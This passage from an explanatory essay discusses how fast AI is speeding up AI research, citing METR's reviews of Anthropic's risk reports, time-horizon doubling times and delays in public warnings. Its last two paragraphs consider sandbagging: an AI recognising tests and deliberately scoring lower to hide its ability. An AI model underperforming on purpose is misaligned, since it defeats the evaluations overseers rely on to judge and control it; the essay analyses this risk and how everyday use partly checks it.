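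Anthropic's own attempts to judge this have been shaky. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February case that it wasn't close to a dangerous acceleration and found that the evidence did not adequately support that conclusion. The case relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. That possibility is also a problem for Jurkovic's reasoning, because a gradual speed-up is harder to recognise than full automation.

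In August, Anthropic reported that its progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic has since said in its filing for a stock market listing that it is over the threshold, based on the current pace and what it expects from its next models.

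The acceleration began around October 2025, and the public learned of METR's estimate 13 months later, though Anthropic knew earlier. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons grow about twelvefold in 13 months, so a warning that takes a year arrives after a large part of a margin of 50 is gone.

People outside the companies have a further disadvantage because the best models are often unreleased. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, while METR's headline figure of a working week is for public models. A new model every month or two is enough to track a time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months. But if it doubled every two or three weeks, as Jurkovic worried it might, it would grow about fivefold between two models trained six weeks apart. The company might then not discover the jump until it tested the second model.

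Jurkovic also acknowledged that a sufficiently capable AI might pretend to be weaker than it is. This would be especially damaging to an inability argument, because a low test score would no longer show a lack of ability. Models can sometimes tell that they are being tested. PulseAugur, a news aggregator, lists this among the concerns in METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6. That review was about whether tests reveal a model's aims, but an AI that recognises a test could also fail it on purpose.

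Everyday use is a partial check for hidden ability. An AI that hid its ability only on tests would do better at work than its scores suggest, but the data from OpenAI's offices show the reverse. An AI could in principle hold back in both places, but it would have to underperform on millions of ordinary tasks while the company using it constantly trained it to do better.
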